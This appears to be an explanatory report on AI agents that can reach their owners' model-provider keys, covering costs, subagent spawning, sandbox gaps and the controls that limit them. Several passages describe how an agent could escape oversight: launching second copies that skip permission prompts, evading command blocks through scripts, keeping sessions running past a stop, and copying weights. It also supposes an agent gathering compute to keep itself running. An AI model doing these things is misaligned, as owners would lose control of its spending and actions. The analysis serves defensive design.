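# AI agents that hold keys to their own model provider, and the risk of self-spawned compute

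## What is a provider key, and why would an agent hold one?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, such as fixing a bug or clearing an inbox. The model usually runs on the hardware of a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that sells access to its models over the internet. Each time the agent needs the model, its software sends the provider some text along with a provider key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the string, including the agent, can run up charges on that account.

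Many people run their agents in a sandbox, which restricts the files, network addresses and permissions an agent can use. A sandboxed agent can still have access to a provider key, which lets it start more copies of a model, spend its owner's money and keep work going after its own session should have ended. Self-spawned compute is the computing power an agent obtains by its own action, whether or not anyone authorised it. Much of it is ordinary and welcome, which is partly why the rest is hard to spot.

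### One step, from prompt to tool call

A model on its own only turns text into more text. A program called the harness makes it an agent by giving it tools, passing it results and controlling when it runs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the example of a user who asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

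The harness first assembles a package of text containing general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the sandbox, the current folder and the user's request. It sends the package to OpenAI's servers in a web request, with the account's credential in a header, a part of the request separate from the main content. The server arranges the package into a prompt, splits the prompt into tokens (units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one) and runs the trained model on them, a process called inference. In Bolin's example, the model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command on the user's own machine, adds the output to the end of the text and sends everything again with the credential attached. This repeats until the model replies with an ordinary message instead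 of a tool call.

The model does not need to see the key to answer a request. The key is in the request's header, and the server builds the prompt from the body, so the key never enters the text the model reads.

Tool calls can change that. They run on the user's machine, and a model with shell access can run `printenv`, which lists the current session's settings, or print a configuration file. If the output includes the key and the harness hasn't filtered it out, the key goes into the next prompt with the rest of the output. The agent may not even need to read the key, because OpenAI's Python library looks for one in the session's settings, according to a comment in the sample code at LLM Reference. An agent can write a few lines of code that call a model, and the library will find the key. In practice, an agent holds a key if it can cause requests that carry it.

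A sandbox can limit an agent's use of a provider key. In the typical arrangement described in OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the operating system confines the agent, usually to the current project folder. Network access is off by default, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. With the network off, a script in the sandbox can't reach the provider even if it has the key. But plenty of normal work, such as installing packages, needs the network, so users switch it on. Bolin also notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that users add from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

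### How keys come within an agent's reach

The commonest place for a key is an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system hands to the programs a user starts. Anthropic's *Authentication* page tells users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that they can supply a key as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. Docker's *Codex* guide, which covers running that agent in a sandbox, gives users a choice between saving the key as a stored secret and exporting it as an environment variable first. (It is also possible to leave the real key with a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds it to the agent's requests.)

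Login files are another place an agent may find provider credentials. On Linux, Claude Code keeps its credentials in a file in the user's home folder that only that user's account can open. That restriction alone doesn't stop an agent running under the same account from reading the file. Codex has a similar file, `auth.json`, which OpenAI tells users to treat like a password.

An agent may also find a key in the project it is working on. Developers often keep an application's settings, including its keys, in a plain text file named `.env` in the project folder. The application loads the file when it starts, as the sample code in Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* guide does before it calls a model. A coding agent works in the project folder, so its sandbox generally gives it access to the folder, including any keys in `.env`.

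An agent may also have a good reason to use such a key. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to build a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page reserves subscription logins for ordinary use of the company's own applications and directs developers who build products to use API keys. The chatbot therefore needs an API key, and the agent can't properly test the chatbot without using that key to make calls. The developer has allowed the agent to spend some money but probably hasn't said how much.

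Personal assistants are given the most access. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, runs on its owner's computer and acts on the owner's behalf. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that it is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. A sample configuration in OpenClaw's *OpenAI* guide has the owner's OpenAI key written directly into it. Security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted by Krebs on Security, says an OpenClaw configuration file contains every credential the agent uses.

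### The agent's own key and the other keys nearby

The credentials an agent can reach are often different from the one it runs on, and they are billed separately. For example, someone may run Codex on a monthly plan while the project folder contains a key to Anthropic's models or an employer's OpenAI key.

Monthly plans and keys are also billed differently. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* listed Plus at $20 a month and Pro from $100, each with a usage limit. Customers could instead use an API key and pay only for the tokens Codex used. This is a metered API, an interface through which programs call a model and the customer pays by use. Docker's *ChatGPT (OpenAI account)* page likewise explains that a subscription covers usage but limits its rate, while with a key the customer pays per token.

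A flat-rate subscription has a quota that halts a runaway agent until it resets, whereas a metered key has no limit unless someone sets one. The quota isn't always a firm limit, since OpenAI lets Plus subscribers buy credits to extend their use. Subscriptions can also have portable credentials. For example, Claude Code can generate a login token for scripts that lasts a year and can only make model requests.

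A user can switch from a subscription to a metered API key without noticing. When Claude Code finds several credentials, it chooses one by a fixed order of priority, in which an `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` in the environment ranks above a subscription login. In an interactive session, the program prompts the user once about whether to use the key and saves the answer. In a non-interactive run, such as one started by a script, it uses the key without asking. OpenAI suggests that Codex users who run out of usage credits might switch to an API key. The change takes one line in a settings file, and at least one Codex session has moved to the metered API in circumstances its owner had not planned for.

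### What a request costs, and what a session costs

Providers charge per million tokens, with separate prices for input (the text they receive), output (the text the model writes) and cached input (text the provider has processed recently and can reuse at lower cost). These standard prices were listed on Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page in late November 2026.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
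|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |

A single request to Claude Fable 5.2 with 20,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 18 cents, of which 16 cents is for the input and 2 cents for the output. The same request costs less than a quarter of a cent on Claude Haiku 5.5.

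For a whole session, Anthropic works through an hour of coding on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The total is 58 cents, of which 8 cents pays for Anthropic's hosting of the session. That is a light hour. The harness re-sends the history at every step, so input piles up much faster than the conversation grows. If the first request contains *S* tokens and each step adds *g* more, then *N* requests send

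*N* × *S* + *g* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

input tokens between them. With a start of 20,000 tokens, 1,000 new tokens per step (half of them the model's output, half tool results) and 200 requests, the total comes to 23.9 million tokens of input against 100,000 of output. At the full Fable price that would be about $195.

Caching is what makes long sessions affordable. Since each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, the provider can charge the cached rate for everything except the new text. Cached input then costs $4.74, storing the new text in the cache costs $2.19 and output costs $4.00, which makes a bit under $11 for the session. GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $16. Double the Fable session to 400 requests and the bill rises to about $30, so twice the work costs nearly three times as much. (In practice Codex, for one, summarises the history when it gets too long, and this flattens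 the curve.)

Real sessions are less predictable than the formula. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. The agents used over a thousand times more tokens than ordinary chat about code, and most of the cost came from input, even with caching. On the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The models consistently underestimated their own token use, and the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

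Those models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), published four months later, found that reruns of the same task description differed by a factor of only 1.34. The two studies may measure spread differently, so this is weak evidence that agents have become more predictable. An agent that launches a job on someone's key may well have only a rough idea of what the job will cost.

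One session at these prices costs about as much as lunch, but an agent whose metered key has no limit can run up charges for five hundred sessions.

### Why a provider key is unlike most secrets

Unlike a database password, a provider key lets an agent pay for another run of the model it runs on, or of a stronger model from the same company if the account has access. The agent can give that run any instructions. It needs only the key and a network connection, not its own server or a copy of the model's weights, the enormous file of numbers that makes up a trained model.

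A few other secrets can also give an agent access to computing power or models. Credentials for a cloud-computing account can rent machines, and some cloud accounts also sell access to models. Claude Code, for example, can run on an Amazon or Google account. A payment card can buy nearly anything, but more slowly. A provider key is the most direct route, and the secret an agent is most likely to find where it works.

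The mapping company TomTom's *Securing your agent* guide, written for developers who build agents on its maps, treats the provider key as more dangerous than the key to TomTom's own service. Map requests all cost roughly the same, but one chat turn can cost a thousand times as much as another. The guide adds that most providers have no way to tie a key to one website, so "a key that works from your page works from anywhere." The same key also gives access to services the application never needs, such as fine-tuning and batch processing. Batch jobs matter particularly for an agent because the provider runs them on its own schedule, and the program that submitted them doesn't have to stay running.

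The key lets the agent use the model but doesn't give it a copy. Each new run starts with no context beyond the text sent to it. The provider can see every call and can cancel the key, which would stop everything that depends on it.

Those records show which account paid for a call. They don't show why the agent made it, and an unwanted call can come about in four quite different ways:

- Accident. Nobody intends the spending. A script loops all night, or a forgotten environment variable puts a subscriber on the metered API.
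- Theft or manipulation by outsiders. Someone copies the key out of an exposed file, or plants text that steers the agent into spending.
- Unauthorised spending in pursuit of an assigned task. The agent is doing the job its user gave it, but it pays with a key, or on a scale, that nobody approved.
- Resource gathering for the agent's own ends. In this hypothetical case the agent obtains computing power to serve a goal that nobody gave it, such as staying in operation.

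An agent could send its provider the same requests whether it is buying extra calls to finish a report or to keep itself running. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence of what the agent was trying to do, which a bill doesn't contain.

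## How does an agent start more instances, and how fast can they multiply?

Each running conversation or task is an instance of the model, and a provider can serve many instances from the same weights. An agent with a shell and a network connection usually has three ways to start a new instance. It can ask its harness for a subagent, start a second copy of the agent program from the command line, or write a script that calls the provider. All three can charge the same account. The owner's limits, instructions and logs mostly cover subagents, partly cover second copies and hardly cover scripts.

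### Subagents from the harness

A subagent is an instance that another agent starts to do a task. Many coding agents support subagents, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March. In Claude Code, the model starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent with a message that describes the task. The harness opens a new conversation with that message, runs the usual loop of requests and tool calls, and returns only the final report to the parent. The subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the parent's, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* guide.

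The harness starts new instances, so it can also block them. The default limits below come from that guide, from OpenAI's *Subagents* page as it stood in June 2026, and from OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* page.

| Product | Layers of subagents | Running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in a session |
| Codex | 1 | 6 open threads |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 for each agent |

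Claude Code enforces its depth limit by withholding the Agent tool from subagents in the third layer, so they have to do their work themselves. When 20 subagents are running, a request for another fails, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. A session has no limit on the total number of subagents. The number running can also exceed 20, because a finished subagent that Claude resumes takes up a slot without any check.

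OpenAI recommends leaving Codex at one layer of delegation, since with more layers a broad instruction to delegate can lead to agents repeatedly starting more agents. OpenAI says the cap on open threads doesn't remove the cost of this. Even one layer can include many workers. An experimental Codex tool reads a spreadsheet file and starts one worker per row, so a 500-row file leads to 500 workers, run a few at a time, each with a default time limit of 30 minutes.

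A subagent generally gets its parent's permissions. In Codex, it inherits the sandbox policy, along with any changes the user made during the session. In Claude Code, if the parent skips permission prompts, its subagents skip them too, whatever their own definitions specify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports tests of both products and of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. A subagent with a shell can therefore usually reach the same provider keys as its parent.

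An owner can give a subagent fewer tools. Without a shell, the subagent can't run scripts, but if it can read files, it may still be able to read a key in a `.env` file.

This route leaves fairly good records. Claude Code saves each subagent's conversation in its own transcript file and keeps it for 30 days by default. If the owner has set up automatic checks on tool calls for the whole session, those checks also run on the subagents' calls.

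### Modes that delegate by default

In June, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. By September, OpenAI had a page, with examples using the GPT-5.6 models, that described a setting called Ultra. Ultra uses the highest reasoning effort and lets the model delegate suitable work to subagents without being asked. At the other settings, the user still has to ask for subagents.

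Developers can switch on subagents directly for OpenAI's newer models. The sample code for OpenAI's *Agents API*, which runs agents through OpenAI's harness, uses GPT-6 Astra with up to four subagents at once. Its instructions tell the model to delegate independent research tasks "when useful", which leaves the number of subagents largely to the model.

Claude Code delegates to a subagent without being asked whenever a task matches that subagent's description. It can also write a dynamic workflow, a script that coordinates many subagents in the background. Workflows are on by default on most paid plans, and the user has to confirm the first one, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. By default, a workflow runs up to 16 agents at once, and Anthropic caps each run at 1,000 agents to stop runaway loops. If each agent cost $2, a run that reached the cap would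 cost $2,000.

According to Anthropic, a setting called ultracode goes further by having Claude plan a workflow for every substantive task, and one request can lead to several workflows in a row. The ordinary limit of 20 subagents no longer applies. Claude Code also stops showing its usual warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is on track to exceed 1.5 million tokens, though that warning is only advice and doesn't pause the run. A user who turns on ultracode has agreed to large runs in general, but may not have a particular number in mind.

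### A second copy from the command line

An agent that can run shell commands can start a new Claude Code session by running `claude -p` followed by a task. The new session carries out the task and exits. Codex has a similar command, `codex exec`. The original agent's harness handles the new session like any other shell command.

The new copy inherits some of the owner's setup from files on the disk. By default, it loads the same settings and CLAUDE.md, the file where developers write standing instructions for Claude Code. If the operating system restricts the first agent's shell commands, it also restricts the programs those commands start.

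Claude Code's cap of 20 applies only to subagents that the model starts with the Agent tool. A second copy of Claude Code is a main session, so it has its own three layers of subagents and its own 20 slots.

An agent that runs the `claude` command also chooses its options. Anthropic lists options that replace the system prompt, skip permission prompts, ignore CLAUDE.md and keep the conversation from being saved to disk. Another limits the number of turns, which is otherwise unlimited. An owner can add a rule that blocks the `claude` command, but such rules deny only commands that match as written, so an agent could get around one by calling the program from a script.

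A second copy can also outlast the first. The command `claude --bg` starts a background session and returns immediately. A separate supervisor process hosts that session, according to Anthropic's *CLI reference*. Stopping the supervisor normally stops its sessions too, but one option leaves them running for the next supervisor to pick up. Closing the original window may therefore stop only one of the agents.

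Attempts to stop a background task can fail. In all five runs for *Ring-0 by Default*, Claude Code's stop tool returned a success message and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex stopped its task cleanly, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool. A task in these tests could be any background command, but an owner would particularly want to stop a second copy of an agent.

### A script that calls the provider

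An agent that can use a key can write a script that calls the provider, and a loop in that script can make a thousand calls. The sandbox still controls which files and network addresses the script can use, and the provider still records each call. But the harness's limits on subagents don't apply to these calls, and its permission prompts don't cover what the new instances do.

The new instance also gets no standing instructions unless the script includes them. The first harness logs the command that ran the script and whatever the script printed, which may be only "done". If the agent doesn't save the conversations, the owner has no local copy of them.

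The new instance can edit files or run commands only if the script carries out its tool calls and sends back the results, as a harness does. Providers now offer features that reduce some of that work. In OpenAI's sample code, a single request to GPT-6.2 Sol asks for three agents to review code, one each for correctness, security and missing tests. Two settings in the request turn on subagents and allow three to run at once. The agent chooses those settings because it writes the script.

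### How fast the numbers grow

Suppose a main agent starts *b* subagents, each of those starts *b* more, and this continues to depth *d*, with the main agent at depth 0. There are *b*^*k* instances at depth *k*, and adding up the layers gives

total = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1)

for any *b* above 1. These are the totals for *b* = 5, with each instance costing $2:

| Depth | Instances | Cost |
|---|---|---|
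| 1 | 6 | $12 |
| 2 | 31 | $62 |
| 3 | 156 | $312 |
| 4 | 781 | $1,562 |
| 5 | 3,906 | $7,812 |

Two dollars is a modest price. The 200-request session on Claude Fable 5.2 in the earlier example cost nearly $11, and 3,906 of those would cost about $43,000. But a real tree is unlikely to be this full, since many subtasks are too small to be worth splitting.

The last row matches OpenClaw's default limits of five layers and five children per agent. The limit on children counts only active ones, so an agent can start a sixth when one of the first five finishes. OpenClaw also limits how many children an agent can have executing at once, but each nested agent that starts others gets its own slots instead of sharing the root's, so the number of slots grows with the tree. A global concurrency limit still applies, which should keep most of the 3,906 agents from running at the same time.

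**A depth limit** makes the biggest difference to a tree like this because most of the instances are in the bottom layer, which holds 3,125 of the 3,906 at depth 5. Limiting the tree to depth 4 cuts the bill by a factor of five, and limiting it to depth 3 cuts it by a factor of 25. But a depth limit doesn't restrict how many subagents each agent can start. With a limit of depth 1, an agent that starts 500 subagents one after another still spends about $1,000.

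**A concurrency limit** mainly controls how fast the agents spend money. If 20 subagents can run at once and each takes ten minutes, 120 can run per hour, at a cost of $240. If the agents keep asking until every subagent has run, the full tree of depth 5 still costs $7,812, but it takes about 33 hours, which gives the owner an extra day to notice.

In practice, Claude Code's limit may also shrink the tree. When the slots are full, it refuses a new subagent instead of queuing the request. A subagent usually waits for its own children before it finishes. If it keeps its slot while it waits, the first 5 children and 15 of their 25 children fill all 20 slots. The third layer can't start until a subagent finishes, and by then the agents may have done the work themselves. The main agent can still start another batch afterwards.

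**A shared budget** limits the total directly. With $100 to spend and $2 per instance, there can be at most 50 instances, whatever the width or depth. The budget has to be shared because 156 instances with their own $5 limits could together spend $780.

In non-interactive runs, Claude Code's `--max-budget-usd` option sets a single spending limit for the main agent and its subagents. Once spending reaches the limit, Claude Code refuses to start more subagents and stops those still running in the background. Anthropic warns that Claude Code estimates the cost itself and that spending can exceed the limit. The total also restarts from zero when a conversation is resumed. The option applies to one run of the program, so it probably wouldn't cover a second copy or a script.

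*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a token budget that all of Codex's subagents share, with 100,000 tokens as the example. OpenAI's list of subagent settings from the same month doesn't include it, so the feature may have been new or experimental. According to Vaughan, cached input counts in full, so 100,000 tokens is a very tight budget. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 at each step would use it up on its fifth request.

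### What a new instance inherits

If the parent and the new instance run on the same model, they use the same weights, so they have the same abilities and general tendencies from training. But the new instance doesn't share the parent's memory of the task, since it starts with only the text it receives.

Claude Code subagents use their parent's model by default, but Claude can start one on a different model. For example, a session on Claude Haiku 5.5 could start a subagent on Claude Fable 5.2 if the organisation's settings allow that model. For short prompts, the subagent's input would cost 80 times as much as input to Haiku 5.5.

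In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts with its own system prompt, the parent's description of the task, some details about the project and usually CLAUDE.md. It doesn't receive the earlier conversation or the files the parent has read. If a developer tells the main agent halfway through a session not to use the company's OpenAI key for tests, a subagent started later won't have that instruction unless the parent includes it in the task description. Putting the rule in CLAUDE.md would help in most cases, but the built-in subagents for exploring and planning skip that file.

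Some subagents, which Anthropic calls forks, do get the parent's full conversation, along with its system prompt and tools. That would include the developer's rule. Claude can start forks on its own by default. A fork can reuse the parent's cached prompt, which makes it cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs all that context. Forks can't start further forks.

A subagent has less contact with the user than its parent. In Claude Code, every subagent except a fork lacks the tool for asking the user questions, although permission requests still appear in the main session. If a subagent isn't sure whether it may spend money, and no permission rule covers the command, it has to decide for itself or mention the problem in its report.

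Claude Code also prevents agents from passing authority to each other through messages. A parent can redirect a subagent, but no agent's message counts as the user's approval for a pending permission request. The subagent's report comes back under a header stating that any claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user. Second copies and scripts lack these safeguards unless the agent builds them.

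An agent that uses a new instance to continue its work after its own session ends has to pass on the information it has, either in the prompt or in files the new instance can read. Anything it leaves out is lost, including the owner's restrictions.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied how safety changes when a group of instances shares a job. They compared a lone agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager split the work into eight pieces and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. They repeated the comparison with five models, typically with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

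In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The test group had 28 cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 a patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

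The teams sacrificed more safety than the lone agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points below the lone agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its instances will behave.

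The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice harm, or to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, a lone agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

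This is decent evidence for the explanation, but it has weaknesses. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours using the transcripts and information about how each run had turned out, which could have biased the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from one company.

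Asking the agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system didn't reliably help either. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's files, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points.

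Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test whether teams overspend on model calls. But a bill has the same structure as the sepsis problem, because it adds up across all the agents and isn't part of any agent's subtask. Each subagent could make a reasonable number of calls while the total far exceeded what the owner would have approved. If the result carries over, giving one agent the running total and the authority to stop the others should work better than telling them all to economize.

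## What does a sandbox still contain if the agent inside can call a model outside it?

A sandbox restricts what a program can do on one machine, but inference happens on the provider's machines. An agent that can call the provider from inside a sandbox can therefore use computing power that the sandbox does not measure or limit.

### Where the opening is

Whether a sandbox needs an opening to the provider depends on what runs inside it. Claude Code's shell sandbox, which is off by default, contains only the commands that the agent runs. The harness runs outside the sandbox and sends requests to the model, so the commands inside don't need access to the provider. The list of allowed domains starts empty, and a command that needs a new domain usually has to wait for approval.

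The cloud version of Codex runs each job in two phases. During setup, programs can use the network and the owner's stored secrets. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the owner has turned on internet access.

Other sandboxes hold the whole agent, including its harness. The agent needs a route to its model to run, so the owner has to allow one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) allows this route even in its otherwise strict reference design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines. The design blocks all traffic by default, then lets the agent reach the cluster's address lookup service, a gateway to its tools and a short list of outside hosts, "typically the model endpoint". This means the only outside company the agent can contact may be the one that sells inference.

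Coding agents often get longer lists of allowed domains. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. The list includes OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The test setup also allows the address of the company behind whichever harness is running. An agent there could reach more than one inference provider, though it would need a key for each.

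Filtering by address is also coarse. Sandboxes commonly send traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each connection before passing it on. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) explains that allowing a domain opens the whole service, because the proxy it describes can check where a connection goes but not what it carries. If a rule lets the harness reach the provider from inside the sandbox, a script running there can generally reach it too.

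*Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers a reinforcement learning project, describes a proxy that filters more precisely. It inspects requests inside the encrypted connection and applies rules to their path and method as well as their host. Such a rule could allow ordinary model calls and refuse batch jobs, but it wouldn't count tokens.

### What the sandbox still guarantees

The sandbox still protects local files. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and the operating system applies the same limits to every process those commands start. If a script in the sandbox calls a hundred instances of a model and runs whatever commands they return, those commands can still write only to the same folders.

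By default, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, and Anthropic leaves it to the owner to list the files to hide. The default settings therefore do more to prevent damage to files than to stop the agent from reading a provider key.

The sandbox also keeps its other network limits. A script that can reach only the provider can't upload the project to some other server or download software from an unknown site. (A model the script calls may have network access of its own, which is the main exception.)

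Local processor use is easy to limit too. A container or virtual machine can cap the processor time and memory available inside it, which would stop an agent from running a large model locally. Claude Code's shell sandbox restricts only file and network access, so an owner who wants a processor limit has to add it some other way.

A processor limit hardly affects calls to a provider, since a script waiting for a reply uses almost no processor time. Limits on network traffic don't help much either. A million tokens of output from Claude Fable 5.2 cost $40 but amount to only about 4 megabytes, the size of a phone photo, since English text averages roughly four characters per token.

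### What a called model can do

A model that an agent calls can act on the world only through tools that someone connects to it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Without tools, a new instance can only return text to the program that called it.

Most tools run on the caller's side, so if the calling script is in a sandbox, the commands it runs for the new instance are too. A background session in Claude Code also runs its shell commands in a sandbox if sandboxing is enabled in its settings.

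Some tools run on the provider's side instead. Anthropic can run web searches, fetch pages and execute code on its own servers, and a single request may lead to several of these operations before the caller gets a reply. OpenAI similarly lets models use remote MCP servers, outside services that supply tools through a shared protocol. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, those connections start from OpenAI's service, not the customer's sandbox.

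Traffic from provider-hosted tools never passes through the sandbox's proxy, so an owner who has blocked the web for an agent may not have blocked it for a model that the agent calls. Outside help could spoil benchmark results, so *Who Grades the Agent?* puts a relay between the agent and the provider. The relay adds the key itself and, by default, forwards only inference requests. This blocks provider-hosted tools and storage on a shared account, where one run could leave material for another.

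Providers set their own limits on these tools. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, lists Google's quota for its code-execution sandboxes as 1,000 execution requests a minute in each region, which customers can ask to raise. These limits exist to manage Google's service, and a quota that suits a large customer is unlikely to do much to protect someone running one coding agent.

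### What the sandbox doesn't limit

The sandbox does not track how many tokens, instances or dollars an agent uses, because that usage accrues on the provider's side. Even if the agent can reach only one address, it can send any number of requests there. An owner who wants a limit has to set it in the harness, in a relay that forwards the requests, or in the provider account.

Shutting down the sandbox also doesn't guarantee that work ends. That depends on where the agent's loop is running. If the loop runs in a container on the owner's machine, deleting the container stops the instance because nothing sends the next request. At most, the provider finishes a reply already under way.

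Closing the connection cancels an ordinary request to OpenAI, but a request sent in background mode keeps running on OpenAI's servers until it finishes or someone cancels it using the ID that OpenAI returned. The feature is meant for tasks that take several minutes, where a dropped connection would otherwise lose the work. If a script started the request and then disappeared along with its container, the owner might not have the ID needed to cancel it.

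A single background response eventually finishes, but a hosted agent can do much more before it stops because the provider runs the agent's loop as well as the model. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service for tasks that last minutes or hours, with a sandbox either in the cloud or on the customer's own machines. If an agent started one of these cloud sessions, deleting that agent's own container wouldn't end the session. The owner could still interrupt the session through the service, and Anthropic keeps the session's event history on its servers.

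### Subagents that outlive their task

Agents can be left running on an organisation's own machines too. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A supervisor agent starts several subagents and gives them work. Someone then stops the supervisor, but the subagents don't get the signal and keep running with nobody overseeing them. Reid and colleagues call these "unauthorised sub-agent instances". The name is a little misleading, since the owner may have approved starting the subagents but no longer permits them to continue.

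They attribute the failure to gaps in how an organisation keeps track of its agents and ends them, and they suggest three controls:

- Recursive shutdown, in which stopping the supervisor also sends a stop signal to its subagents.
- A maximum lifespan, after which an agent shuts down whether or not it has received a signal.
- Caps on the number of subagents running at once, their rate of API calls and the resources they use.

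Recursive shutdown is the neatest of these, but the supervisor must know which agents it started and be working well enough to signal them. The shutdown may miss a second copy of an agent launched from the command line. A maximum lifespan works even if the supervisor has crashed. Caps limit the cost of orphaned subagents without ending them.

Suppose five subagents lose their supervisor at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and each runs one 200-request session on Claude Fable 5.2 every hour, at about $11 a session. By 9 a.m. on Monday, they have run for 63 hours and spent about $3,500. If they had been set to shut down after two hours, they would have spent about $110.

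Reid and colleagues describe a way systems can fail, but don't estimate how often it happens. Some of the necessary conditions exist in current products. In Claude Code, ordinary subagents run in the same process as their parent, so ending that process should end them too. But background sessions can outlast the window that started them, and typing `/exit` while attached to one leaves it running. A background session resumes when the computer wakes from sleep, but shutting the computer down stops it.

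Claude Code has a screen that lists background sessions, which makes them much easier to find. But according to Anthropic's *agent view* guide, subagents don't get their own rows, so a user can see that a session is busy but not how many subagents it has.

The background commands that survived Claude Code's stop tool in *Ring-0 by Default* were ordinary processes, so they are only indirect evidence about subagents. But they suggest that owners shouldn't assume closing an agent closes everything it started.

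Agents that keep running aren't necessarily hard to supervise. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness designed to keep both main agents and subagents running after the user disconnects. The harness records which agent started which, and the user can view the whole tree, read an agent's history or give it new instructions. This seems better than relying on agents to shut down at the right time, because the owner can check a list of them.

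### Provider calls, rented hardware and copied weights

Besides calling a provider, an agent could get more computing power by renting a server and running an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. It could also copy the weights of the model it runs on and start that model elsewhere. These routes differ greatly in how hard they are to begin and to stop.

| Route | What the agent needs | Who can see it | Who can cut it off |
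|---|---|---|---|
| Calling its own model through the provider | A key and a network route to the provider | The provider, from the requests; the account owner, from usage records and bills | The provider, the account owner or whoever runs the sandbox's network |
| Renting hardware for an open-weight model | A cloud account or a way to pay, the weights and the ability to set up a server | The hosting company, from the machine's activity; the account or card owner, from the bill | The hosting company or the owner of the account or card |
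| Copying its own weights | Access to the weight files and hardware that can run them | The provider, if it detects the copying; later, whoever operates the new hardware | Whoever controls each machine with a copy |

Provider calls are the easiest to start because they take only one web request. They are also the easiest for the provider to end, since it can refuse further requests.

The account owner may see less than the provider. According to *Beyond Training*, customers of Google's Vertex AI have to opt in to keep logs of requests and responses. OpenAI stores background request data for only about ten minutes if a customer has a zero-retention arrangement. Owners who haven't opted in, or who have such an arrangement, could learn from a bill that someone used a lot of tokens but have no way to find out what for.

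An agent that rents hardware to run an open-weight model no longer depends on its original provider. The company that released the model can't disable copies that people have already downloaded. The hosting company can switch off the server, but it doesn't normally receive the prompts as a model provider does, so it has less information about what the agent is doing. Renting is also more work for the agent, which must pay for a suitable machine, install the model and keep it working.

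The owner of the first machine might notice the preparations. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a tool that looks for unapproved agents on company computers, partly by comparing their network connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. One entry is Hugging Face, a popular site for downloading open weights. The site has other uses, so the tool treats a connection to it alone as weak evidence.

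The same catalogue includes platforms that host open-weight models and let customers call them over the internet. Using one is much more like making an ordinary provider call than renting a server, because the agent needs a key that the platform can cancel.

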